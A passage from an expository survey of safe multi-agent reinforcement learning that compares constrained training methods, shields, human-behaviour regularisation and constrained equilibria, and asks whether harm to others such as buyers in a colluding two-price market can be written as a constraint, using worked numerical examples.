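| Method | Best reward within the limit | Final cost | Highest cost during training | Evaluation episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
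| MAPPO, ignores costs | 866 | 525.3 | 305–826 | 50–76% |
| HAPPO, ignores costs | 1,023 | 536.1 | 494–838 | 54–82% |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 0–27 | 0–1% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 3–4 | 0% |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 126–154 | 29–45% |

Co2PO earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its peak cost was at least five times the limit. In their summary, Patel and Truong report an even higher average peak cost of 231, which doesn't match their figures for the separate tasks. Co2PO also needed 1.6 to 2.8 million of about three million training steps to find policies within the limit, while MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 16,000. Patel and Truong acknowledge that such violations may be unacceptable in some real systems. A developer who trains only in simulation might reasonably accept them for the extra reward, but one whose agents learn among real people probably should not.

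Setting a cost limit does not ensure that agents stay within it. In two harder navigation tasks, every method exceeded the limit of 25 in every evaluation episode, and average final costs ranged from 47 to 87.

The epigraph form is a newer alternative to the Lagrangian method. Instead of adding two goals together with a weight, it trains on whichever goal is doing worse. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, use it to stop agents from neglecting their task while they explore. Each agent earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, on the condition that the team's reward does not fall below its earlier level. The method scores an action by

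min(A, S)

where A is how much the action improves the team's reward compared with the earlier policy, and S is the expected exploration bonus minus a target that rises during training. Suppose an action has an A of −2 and an S of 10. A weighted sum that counts exploration at half value gives −2 + 5 = 3, so training would encourage the action. The epigraph form gives −2 and discourages it, however new the resulting state might be.

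Son and colleagues report that their method did consistently well on three sets of cooperative tasks, whereas a Lagrangian version worked well only with a suitable starting value of λ. But they report no measure of harm, and their constraint protects the reward the team already earns rather than anyone's safety. If two sellers had settled on a collusive price, the method would discourage price cuts that reduce their joint profit. Other researchers have used the epigraph form with safety costs.

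### One limit for the team or one for each agent

When two robots collide, it is often unclear which one's safety limit the collision should count against. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) compared separate limits for each agent with a single limit for the whole team. To make the comparison fair, they set each individual limit to the team limit divided by the number of agents.

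Splitting a team limit of 20 collisions equally among ten rovers would allow each rover two. A rover working in a crowded area might exceed its two even if the whole team has had only eight. A shared limit would permit this, but the algorithm must then estimate costs from every agent's observations and actions, which gets harder as the team grows. A shared limit also doesn't control how the collisions are distributed, so all 20 could damage the same rover.

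In the main experiment, several rovers had to observe the same point at the same time. With Aydeniz and colleagues' method, E2C, they earned about as much reward as rovers without a limit and had about half as many collisions. Team limits worked better than individual ones as the number of rovers increased. The two kinds of limit did not differ significantly in two games against an opponent, keep-away and predator-prey. In the short version, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (2025), the team limit did better in one of two tasks.

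Limits can also stop agents from exploring enough to learn the task. In the games against an opponent, agents trained with an earlier constrained method learned to stand still, which prevented collisions but also made them fail.

A common remedy is to reward agents for choosing their actions more randomly. Under a tight limit, this made the rovers perform worse because they kept breaking the limit, which raised λ until the penalty outweighed the task reward. E2C instead rewards agents for observing something unfamiliar. In the rover tasks, the basic bonus is one divided by the number of times the agent has made a similar observation in that episode, so it is 1 the first time and 1/4 the fourth. This gives the agent a reason to go somewhere new without making its movements erratic. Agents with no exploration bonus had slightly fewer collisions but did the task much worse.

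When a limit applies to the whole team, the algorithm has to determine which agent should change its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep going. If the algorithm penalises all three equally, they may get stuck.

SafeDiSTL uses a model of how the robots and the load move to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the worst violation in the episode. It adds a penalty only when the violation becomes worse than before, and divides this penalty according to the robots' influence. For example, if the violation grows by 2 and three robots account for 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the influence, their penalties are 4.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which still average 2. SafeDiSTL completed the transport task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods.

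This calculation measures how much an action matters, but not whether it helps or hurts, so a robot that pulls the load away from the obstacle may also receive a large charge.

### Blocking actions before they happen

A shield checks every action an agent proposes, during training and afterwards, and replaces the unsafe ones, so it can prevent a violation the first time an agent attempts it. To build one, engineers need a rule, such as "two robots must never occupy the same square", and a model of how actions change the parts of the environment that the rule covers. A program uses both to work out which actions are unsafe because they could lead to an unavoidable violation.

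*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) compares two kinds of shield. A central shield checks the combined action of all the agents, and the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a grid of 100 squares, two robots have 10,000 possible combinations of positions and five have ten billion. A factored shield divides the problem into parts, each with its own shield that checks only some of the agents at any moment. Both kinds prevented every collision during learning, and the agents learned about as fast and as well as without a shield. But the researchers had to divide each problem by hand, using what they knew about it.

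Later designs reduce the work in other ways. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes dynamic shields, which merge when agents come close, and develops individual shields that rely on assumptions about the other agents. In a line of cars, for instance, each shield might assume that the car in front will never brake harder than a set limit, and hold its own car to the same limit. The guarantee fails if one car has no shield.

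Li and Azizan reduce the search by finding safe actions for one agent at a time while holding the others' policies fixed. With ten agents and five actions each, a joint search would have to check almost ten million combinations in every state, while their method checks 50 actions. But it may miss safe behaviour that requires several agents to change their policies together.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, place a filter similar to a shield on every agent. A learned policy chooses a nearby point to head for, and a fixed controller removes any part of the movement that would bring the agent too close to its nearest neighbours. The safe distance includes room to brake, given by v²/(2a), where v is the speed at which two agents approach each other and a is their combined maximum deceleration. Two agents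 approaching each other at 2 m/s with a combined maximum deceleration of 2 m/s² need an extra metre.

In six simulated environments, between 98.6% and 99.9% of Guo and colleagues' agents stayed safe for a whole run. With the filter but without the learned policy, at least 96% stayed safe, but many got stuck or took poor routes. In one drone task, 43% of these agents reached their goals safely, compared with 94% under the full method. The filter also worked from the start of training, when agents under other methods were having many accidents.

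| Design | What it checks | What engineers must supply | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | The combined action of all agents | A rule and a model covering every agent | Exponentially with the number of agents |
| Factored shield | The actions of agents in one part of the problem | A rule, a model and a way to divide the problem | With the size of the parts |
| Individual shields with promises | One agent's action | A rule, a model and promises that all agents keep | With the number of separate shields |
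| Guo and colleagues' filter | One agent's movement near its neighbours | Equations of motion and braking limits | With the number of agents and the neighbours each one checks |

All these designs depend on an accurate model. Guo and colleagues' proof assumes continuous time and known equations of motion, with each agent controlling only its own movement. Their simulation used discrete time steps and let agents see only part of their surroundings, which explains the few remaining violations. A shield for a market would need a model of how rivals and buyers respond to prices, and engineers know those responses far less precisely than they know how a drone brakes.

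### What counts as harm in these experiments

These experiments mostly define harm as physical accidents or speeding. Gu and colleagues count contact with unsafe areas, and Guo and colleagues count agents that come too close to one another or to an obstacle. Aydeniz and colleagues count collisions between rovers. In other tasks, they count the times a robot falls over or gets too near a wall or a bomb. Patel and Truong's tasks penalise speeding and contact with hazards.

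In most of the multi-agent tests, all the agents share a reward. A crash often delays the task, so the team already has a reason to avoid it. An exploitative strategy is harder to restrain because the agent gains reward from the harm itself. In Aydeniz and colleagues' predator-prey game, the pursuing team must limit its collisions, but this limit does not protect the opponent, which loses points each time the team scores by catching it.

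The mathematics also allows costs that are not physical. If engineers could measure what buyers lose to high prices, they could put that number into J_C and use the same update for λ. A shield could enforce a social norm instead of a minimum distance. But low collision rates are weak evidence that either method would work when the agents profit most by harming someone.

### Staying close to human behaviour

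Engineers can also restrict agents without defining harm, by penalising behaviour that people would rarely choose. They first train a reference policy, τ, to imitate records of human behaviour. The learning agent then maximises

J_R − β KL(π‖τ)

where π is the agent's policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. MACPO's trust region uses the same measure to keep an agent close to its own previous policy, so many small updates can still take it a long way from where it started. A fixed human reference keeps pulling it back.

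For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose that in a certain position, people betray an ally 10% of the time, and betrayal is worth 2 points more than loyalty. With β at 4, the agent betrays its ally about 15% of the time. With β at 1, the figure is 45%, and with β at 0.5, it is 86%. A weak penalty therefore lets the agent exploit others much more often than people do.

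The seven-player board game Diplomacy shows why researchers use such a reference. Players need allies to progress but may turn on them at any time. Agents trained only by self-play may cooperate badly with people, whose habits they have never learned. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty of this kind to self-play in a version without messages. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two of their agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

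Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used only 30 minutes of human driving data to keep simulated cars close to human driving during self-play. Without a human reference, the cars could settle on conventions that work among themselves but surprise a human driver, such as an unusual rule about who goes first at a junction. The trained cars reached their destinations 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time, while driving more like people.

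The penalty can act from the first step of training, before the agent has done any harm. It most strongly discourages actions that people almost never take. If people choose an exploit once in a million decisions and β is 1, the exploit must be worth about 14 points more than the alternatives before the agent uses it half the time. But the penalty doesn't distinguish new ways to cheat from new ways to help, so it also discourages useful discoveries.

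Penalizing agents for departing from a reference policy learned from human behaviour gives much less protection against familiar kinds of exploitation than against new ones. Diplomacy players betray their allies, drivers cut in and follow too closely, and sellers have colluded on prices for centuries. If a pricing agent learned its reference policy from a cartel's records, the penalty would discourage it from charging a competitive price. Developers could remove such behaviour from the data, but they would first have to decide which human behaviour counts as exploitation.

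## Can agents learning under shared constraints reach a stable outcome?

Agents trained to respect a limit, as in Gu and colleagues' work, may still never stop adjusting to one another. A shared constraint makes a stable outcome harder to reach, because a change by one agent can use up part of the limit that another was relying on.

### Equilibrium under a shared limit

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Under shared constraints, the agents' joint policy must also be within the limits, and the definition considers only changes that keep it there. Formally, a permitted joint policy π is an equilibrium if, for every agent i,

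Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) for every πᵢ′ that keeps (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) within the limits

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected total reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. Game theorists call this a constrained or generalised Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two agents share a resource, such as water from a reservoir. Agent 1 takes x₁ and agent 2 takes x₂. Each wants as much as possible, but x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1. If they take 0.3 and 0.4, either can gain by taking more, so this is not an equilibrium. Taking 0.5 each is an equilibrium, because neither can take more without breaking the limit and either would lose by taking less. The same is true of every split that uses the whole resource, including 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 and 0, which leaves agent 2 with nothing.

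The limit prevents overuse of the reservoir but doesn't guarantee agent 2 a share. When agent 1 takes everything, agent 2 would gain by taking 0.2, but the definition excludes that change because the total would be 1.2, which is above the limit. Obeying the limit therefore leaves agent 2 with nothing, even though agent 1 accounts for all the use.

### When an equilibrium exists

Altman and Shwartz proved the classical existence result in 2000. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012) restates it for constrained Markov games with finitely many states and actions. If such a game meets the strong Slater condition, it has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. For long-run average costs instead of discounted ones, the proof also requires an assumption about how the game moves between states.

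Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008) state the condition for a related class of games in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*. For some margin δ > 0, every agent must have a policy that keeps its costs at least δ below its limits, whatever the other agents do. Their proof first fixes the other agents' policies, so each agent faces a single-agent constrained problem. The margin ensures that a small change in the others' policies cannot suddenly remove all the agent's good options. A fixed-point theorem then shows that there is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others.

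*On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes this condition as often unrealistic. In traffic, for example, every car would have to be able to avoid collisions no matter how the others drove.

Without the condition, a game in which each agent has its own limit may have no equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, prove this with a two-player game that could describe two factories on a canal. Each factory chooses what share of its waste to treat, and each must draw clean water, which requires the other to treat at least half of its waste. If both do so, both limits hold, but either factory can save money by treating nothing, because its own water stays clean. Under the definition of equilibrium for individual limits, a change has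 to satisfy only the limits of the agent that makes it, so no permitted outcome is stable.

If both factories must meet both requirements, treating exactly half each becomes an equilibrium. Neither factory may cut its treatment, because that would break a limit it shares. It therefore matters whose limit a harm counts against, because an agent has no reason to stop causing harm if only the victim has to meet the limit.

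Shared limits also make it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. Rosen showed in 1965 that one exists if each agent's reward is concave in its own choice and the set of permitted joint choices is convex, meaning that any average of two permitted joint choices is also permitted. The reservoir game meets these conditions, although it fails the strong Slater condition because when agent 1 takes everything, agent 2 can stay within the limit only by taking nothing, which leaves no slack. Jordan and Kamgarpour extend the result to many permitted sets that are not convex. They require only that each agent's permitted choices form a convex set when the other agents' choices are fixed, and that wherever the limits bind, every agent can move away from them.

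Ni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for correlated equilibria, in which agents can coordinate their random choices. Hakami and Dehghan (2014), in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe a trusted referee who privately recommends an action to each agent, where no agent gains by departing from its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Ni and colleagues show that the strong Slater condition can't simply be dropped when agents have individual limits, but a much weaker condition is enough when all the limits are shared.

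### Why a permitted strategy can be hard to find

Even if an equilibrium exists, agents may struggle to find any joint strategy that satisfies the constraints. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Witsenhausen that this problem is NP-hard, even for two players whose constraints involve only products of their choices. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

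Two robots meeting in a corridor show where the difficulty comes from. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If robot 1 keeps left with probability x and robot 2 with probability y, independently, they collide with probability

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)

If the limit is zero, the robots must either both always keep left or both always keep right. If each robot chooses at random, they collide half the time. With 20 corridors, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Further limits can link the corridors, for example by requiring traffic to keep left in at least one of corridors 3, 8 and 15. With enough such limits, finding a permitted strategy means solving a large logic puzzle.

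This problem doesn't arise when there is only one constraint. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) points out that agents can temporarily ignore their rewards and look for the joint policy with the lowest cost. This is an ordinary single-agent problem with a large set of actions. It always has a deterministic solution, so each agent can carry out its own part.

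Learning can still be hard when agents start from a permitted point. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) show in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, in every three-player Markov game, that independently learning agents all come to do about as well as their best alternative policies in hindsight. The result relies on standard assumptions about computational complexity. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, prove a related hardness result for games with discounted rewards, but also give an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. Both results are for games without constraints, so shared constraints add to a problem that is already hard.

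### Games with a potential function

Researchers have made more progress on potential games. In these games, a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward:

Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π) = Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

Games in which a team shares one reward are potential games, and so are some competitive games, such as drivers choosing between congested roads. Rock-paper-scissors is not one, because its winning moves form a cycle and the potential Φ can't rise at every step of a cycle.

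The permitted joint policy with the highest Φ is always an equilibrium, because an agent could gain from a permitted change only if that change raised Φ further, which is impossible. But Φ does not necessarily measure fairness or the welfare of anyone outside the game. In the reservoir game, Φ is x₁ + x₂, so an equal split has the same Φ as a split of 1 and 0.

**Why a penalty may not be enough.** Agents might try to maximise Φ with the Lagrangian method, which penalises them by λ for each unit of cost. Alatur and colleagues show that this can fail. In their example, two agents each choose A or B. Both earn 3 if they both choose A, 4 if they both choose B, and 2 if they differ. Choosing B together has a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed ½. The best permitted policy is for each agent to choose B about 71% of the time, which earns 3.09 on average.

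No value of λ leads the agents to the 71% policy. If λ is below 1, they do best by always choosing B together, at twice the permitted cost. If λ is above 1, they do best by always choosing A. At λ = 1, these two options tie and both beat the 71% policy. A shared coin would solve the problem, since choosing A together half the time and B together the other half earns 3.5 at exactly the permitted cost. With separate coins, the agents often mismatch and earn only 2.75. The example disproves a general guarantee but doesn't show that failure is common, and Lagrangian methods have performed well in many cooperative experiments.

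Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts from a permitted joint policy. In each round, every agent computes its best permitted response to the others' current policies, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a small tolerance ε. Each switch raises Φ by more than ε/2, and Φ is bounded, so the algorithm stops within 2nH/ε rounds for n agents, H steps per game and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With two agents, six steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is at most 240 rounds.

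The agents in this version know how the environment works. If they must learn it by acting, and must stay within the limit as they do, the bound on the experience they need grows with 1/ε⁵, where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 32. Every single-agent problem they solve must also have a policy that stays below the limit by some margin. If an agent's solution slightly exceeds the limit, the process can get stuck at a joint policy that is not permitted.

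**Learning at the same time.** *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method in which all the agents update together in small steps instead of taking turns. Each agent sees the shared state and its own actions, rewards and costs. The analysis assumes that every agent has the same cost function, and the paper leaves different cost functions for future work. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that the method does not guarantee that the agents stay within the limit while they learn.

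Jordan and Kamgarpour's own algorithm, first released in September 2025, does guarantee this, for one-shot games with continuous choices. The agents must start strictly inside the limits. Each then maximises its own reward plus a barrier term, which for a single limit is

η log(slack)

where slack is the distance left before the limit and η is a small constant. The term falls towards minus infinity as the slack runs out, which pushes the agents away from the limit. The agents also take smaller steps when there is little slack or when there are many agents, so that their simultaneous moves cannot add up to a violation. They need no communication, but they do need exact information about how their own choices affect their rewards and the shared constraint. In a simulated network, five players sent traffic over links with limited capacity and approached an equilibrium without ever exceeding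 the limits.

| Method | Coordination | Required in advance | Whose costs | Within the limit while learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues | Agents take turns | A permitted joint policy | Shared by all | Yes, if every single-agent solution is permitted |
| Jordan and colleagues | None | A Slater-type condition | Identical for all | Not guaranteed |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | No communication, but a common rule for step sizes | A joint strategy strictly inside the limits | Shared by all | Yes, with exact information |

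The choice of algorithm also affects how the agents divide the resource. If both agents in the reservoir game start at zero and take turns, whichever moves first takes everything. Under the barrier method, both agents' incentives to take more are always equal, so their shares grow at the same rate and each ends with almost half. If they start at 0.1 and 0.5, they end near 0.3 and 0.7, because the method preserves the initial gap. An agent that secretly tripled its step size would get about three-quarters of what was left.

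### Which assumptions hold among rivals?

Rivals are unlikely to take turns. Jordan and colleagues give a pollution tax and a local energy market as examples where competition rules out coordination. Competing sellers that agreed to take turns setting prices might also violate antitrust law.

It is more plausible that agents start from a policy the constraints permit. Firms that already operate below a pollution cap could start from their current emissions, though a new entrant might use up the room left under the cap. Identical constraint costs are realistic if a regulator sets one cap for everybody and publishes total emissions, but not if each firm must meet its own safety limit. Few real markets will match a potential function exactly. Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, allow a bounded mismatch and show that an approximate equilibrium exists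 whenever at least one permitted policy exists.

All these results also assume that every agent obeys the limit. The definition of equilibrium doesn't rule out an agent gaining by breaking the limit, so a regulator or a shield has to prevent that. Suppose agent 1 in the reservoir game drops its barrier term and keeps taking more. As the slack shrinks, agent 2's barrier makes it cut back, and agent 1 takes what agent 2 gives up until it has everything. If agent 1 can draw more than 1 in total, it can break the limit whatever agent 2 does, and the logarithm in agent 2's rule is then undefined.

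The strong Slater condition would help if one agent broke its limits but kept to a fixed policy. The others could treat that agent as part of the environment, and each could still meet its own limits, so Altman and Shwartz's theorem would still guarantee an equilibrium among them. The weaker conditions for shared limits do not guarantee this, because they require only that the agents can meet the limits together.

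Designers can check in advance whether an agent could satisfy a shared constraint regardless of what the other agents do. In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, Feng, Dorothy and Fu treat all the other agents as a single opponent that tries to make the shared cost as high as possible, while the agent tries to keep it low. If the agent can still hold the cost below the limit, no defector can force a violation. But the policy that achieves this may be useless for the agent's own task.

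## Can harm to others be written as a constraint?

Constrained learning methods start from a cost function chosen in advance. In most experiments, this function counts collisions, which a program can detect. Harm to a co-worker or a customer is harder to quantify because it depends on what that person values and what would otherwise have happened to them.

Researchers have tried adding other people's welfare to the agent's reward, comparing each outcome with that of a different action, and writing social norms as logical rules. Each approach works for some harms. A small market with two prices shows where they have difficulty.

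### A market with two prices

Two sellers each pay 0.5 to make a unit, and each may charge 2 or 3. In every period, ten buyers each buy one unit. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. The table shows one seller's profit per period.

| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Seller charges 3 | 0 | 12.5 |

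A seller earns more by charging 2 whatever the rival does, so in a one-off market both sellers charge 2. If both charge 3, the buyers together pay 10 more per period.

When the market repeats, a threat can keep the price at 3. Suppose each seller charges 3 until somebody charges 2, and from then on charges 2 forever. A seller that cuts its price earns 15 once and 7.5 in every later period, while a seller that stays at 3 earns 12.5 every time. With a discount factor of γ, staying at 3 is at least as profitable if

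12.5/(1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 7.5γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. The pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues simulated had a discount factor of 0.95, so sellers that patient would find this threat easily strong enough.

### Adding others' welfare to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues change what the agent is trying to achieve. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task before anyone else starts. It collects its own reward as usual, and on reaching its final state s′ it also receives

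γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the total reward that somebody else can expect from s′ onwards. The designers may not know who will come next or what that person will want, so they give each candidate V a probability P(V). The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how heavily the agent weights other people's rewards relative to its own. If the others act at the same time as the agent, it instead receives a share of their estimated rewards at every step.

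In one test, a learning agent and an agent with a fixed policy shared a grid world. Each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory.

| Weight on the other agent, α₂ | What the learning agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

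Returning the key loses the learner 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so a very small weight on the other agent's points was enough to prevent the harm. Returning the key is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011.

A large weight on one agent can lead the learner to harm others. In another example, one agent loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. With a weight of 10 on that agent, the learner gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

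The basic formula has no baseline, so it rewards helping others as well as penalising harm to them. A variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off. In a game where several agents want to play with a doll, the basic formula makes the learner move the doll closer to most of them. Under the variant, the learner leaves the doll alone, because moving it would leave one agent worse off.

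The starting state is a poor baseline if sellers are already keeping prices high. Suppose both sellers in the two-price market are charging 3 when training begins. If one cuts its price to 2, it gains 2.5 that period, its rival loses 12.5 and the buyers save 10. A seller that gives its rival's profit a weight above 0.2 and ignores the buyers won't cut its price. Including the buyers under the start-state rule wouldn't help, because the cut would leave them better off than at the start and the rule doesn't count gains. Concern for others can therefore sustain a cartel even if neither seller threatens the other, depending on whose welfare the designers include.

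The designers also need to know the other agents' welfare. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that suitable value functions are available and leave open how to get them. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes any weight hard to interpret.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) proposes a way to estimate another agent's welfare without knowing its rewards. The learner uses its own experience to estimate how good its position would be if the two swapped places. In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. Robots that gave this estimate more weight injured the cat less often. They also took longer to learn to survive, partly because the cat was the only danger and left the room once injured.

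This assumes that the same outcomes are bad for both agents, which is reasonable for falls and collisions. But a pricing agent has never bought anything, so it has no experience to help it estimate how a high price affects a buyer. It could estimate quite well how its prices affect a rival seller, but concern for the rival would discourage it from cutting prices.

### Comparing with what would have happened

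Two treatments can have the same survival rate and still do different amounts of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but half of the people treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered on their own.

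To measure this difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If the actual outcome is y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default action might have produced, and U is how good an outcome is for the person affected. Taking the maximum with zero means that benefits in some cases cannot cancel harm in others. The agent then maximises U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

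Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a sequence of decisions. For a person in state x, let Y(a) be the outcome under action a and Y(a′) the outcome under a reference action. The harm rate is the probability that a leaves the person worse off:

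HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

The harm value also counts how much worse off they are:

HQ(x; a, a′) = E[max(0, Y(a′) − Y(a)) | x]

Both depend only on the state and the action once the designers have fixed the reference action. Some harm to others can therefore be written as a constraint, with either one as the cost function and a limit on its discounted total. Li and colleagues mainly use a penalty instead, subtracting β × HR from the outcome at each step, and show that a constraint with a suitable limit leads to the same policy.

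The penalty was tested on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible treatments each month. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. Depending on the settings, the harm-averse policies had outcomes between 4.90 and 5.70 and harm rates between 6.5% and 13%. Because the method learns from existing records, it does not need to try new treatments on anyone.

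No patient receives both treatments at once, so even unlimited data cannot show how often one treatment would have been worse for the same person. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation, ρ, between a person's two possible outcomes. Suppose a treatment improves the average outcome by 1, and outcomes under each treatment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The treatment then harms about 24% of patients if ρ is 0, but only about 1% if ρ is 0.9. The same records are consistent with both figures, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of correlations.

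Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever applies the measure, and that choice can decide whether any harm occurred. If a doctor with a duty to treat a patient does nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is treatment, so the doctor may have done harm. For a passer-by, the default is normally to do nothing, so the harm is zero if they don't act.

In the two-price market, a natural default is to charge the competitive price of 2. When both sellers charge 3, each does 10 of harm per period by this measure, because either could have saved the buyers 10 by charging 2. The total is 20, twice what the buyers lost. A regulator capping total harm would have to avoid counting the same loss twice.

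The measured harm also depends on whether the calculation includes other agents' reactions. Richens and colleagues discuss a thief, Alice, who robs Bob moments before another thief would have done so. Bob is no worse off overall, but Alice has harmed him directly. To calculate direct harm, they hold the other thief's behaviour fixed. Holding other agents' behaviour fixed in the market example gives a harm of 10 for the current period. Including reactions raises the figure, because a price cut now would trigger the threat and bring the price down to 2 permanently. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying at 3 then costs the buyers 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200.

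In both sets of experiments, the agent was trying to help the same people it might harm. Neither tested an agent that profited from the harm, or one facing rivals that responded to its choices.

### Norms as logical rules

A designer can also forbid certain behaviour without measuring anyone's welfare. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write norms as short logic programs. One of their rules, put into words, is that an action is unsafe if it means stopping the game early. The program gives each action a probability of being safe, and the shield changes the agent's policy π to

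π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. Suppose an agent defects 80% of the time, and the program rates defecting as 25% safe and cooperating as completely safe. The original policy is then safe with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the shielded agent defects 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 50% of the time. If the program rates defecting as 0% safe, the agent never defects.

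Chatterji and Acar prove that shielded agents follow the rules at least as well, on average, as the same agents without a shield. A rule that only makes an action less likely doesn't prevent every violation.

In their public-goods game, each player either keeps its coins or invests them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who invested nothing. With two players, investing benefits the group when f is above 1, but benefits the investor only when f is above 2. The value of f changes randomly from round to round.

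Unshielded pairs learned to react to each round's f, defecting below 1 and cooperating above 2. The shield instead pushed agents to invest when the average f so far was at least 1, and to keep their coins otherwise. Shielded pairs cooperated more consistently and generally earned as much or more. When f averaged 0.5, they earned slightly less because they missed occasional rounds in which investing would have been profitable.

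When f averages between 1 and 2, a player gains on average by keeping its coins. In that case, this shield enforces the designers' view of good behaviour against the players' own incentives, although the paper describes it as guiding agents towards the game's expected Nash equilibrium. A rule against exploitation would also have to override players' incentives.

With five players, Chatterji and Acar used a simpler shield that always made an agent invest, and gave it to only some of the players. When f averaged between 1 and 5, cooperation and rewards rose with the number of shielded players. The effect was strongest when all the agents shared one neural network, because the unshielded agents then picked up the shielded agents' behavior. They did so even when f averaged 0.5 and invested coins lost half their value on average, which reduced both their own earnings and the group's.

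Rules written in advance can cause the same problem in a market. A shield that forbids charging 3 works in the two-price market, since both sellers then charge 2 and the buyers save 10 per period. But if the cost of making a unit rises to 2.4, a seller that charges 2 loses 0.4 on every sale. The competitive price is then 3, the only price at which sellers can stay in business, and the shield forbids it. A better rule would allow 3 when costs are high, but someone would have to check the costs, and the sellers have a reason to exaggerate them.

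### Harm in how a policy would respond

The threat in the two-price market raises a different difficulty. Compare two policies:

- **Steady:** always charge 3.
- **Trigger:** charge 3 until somebody charges 2, then charge 2 forever.

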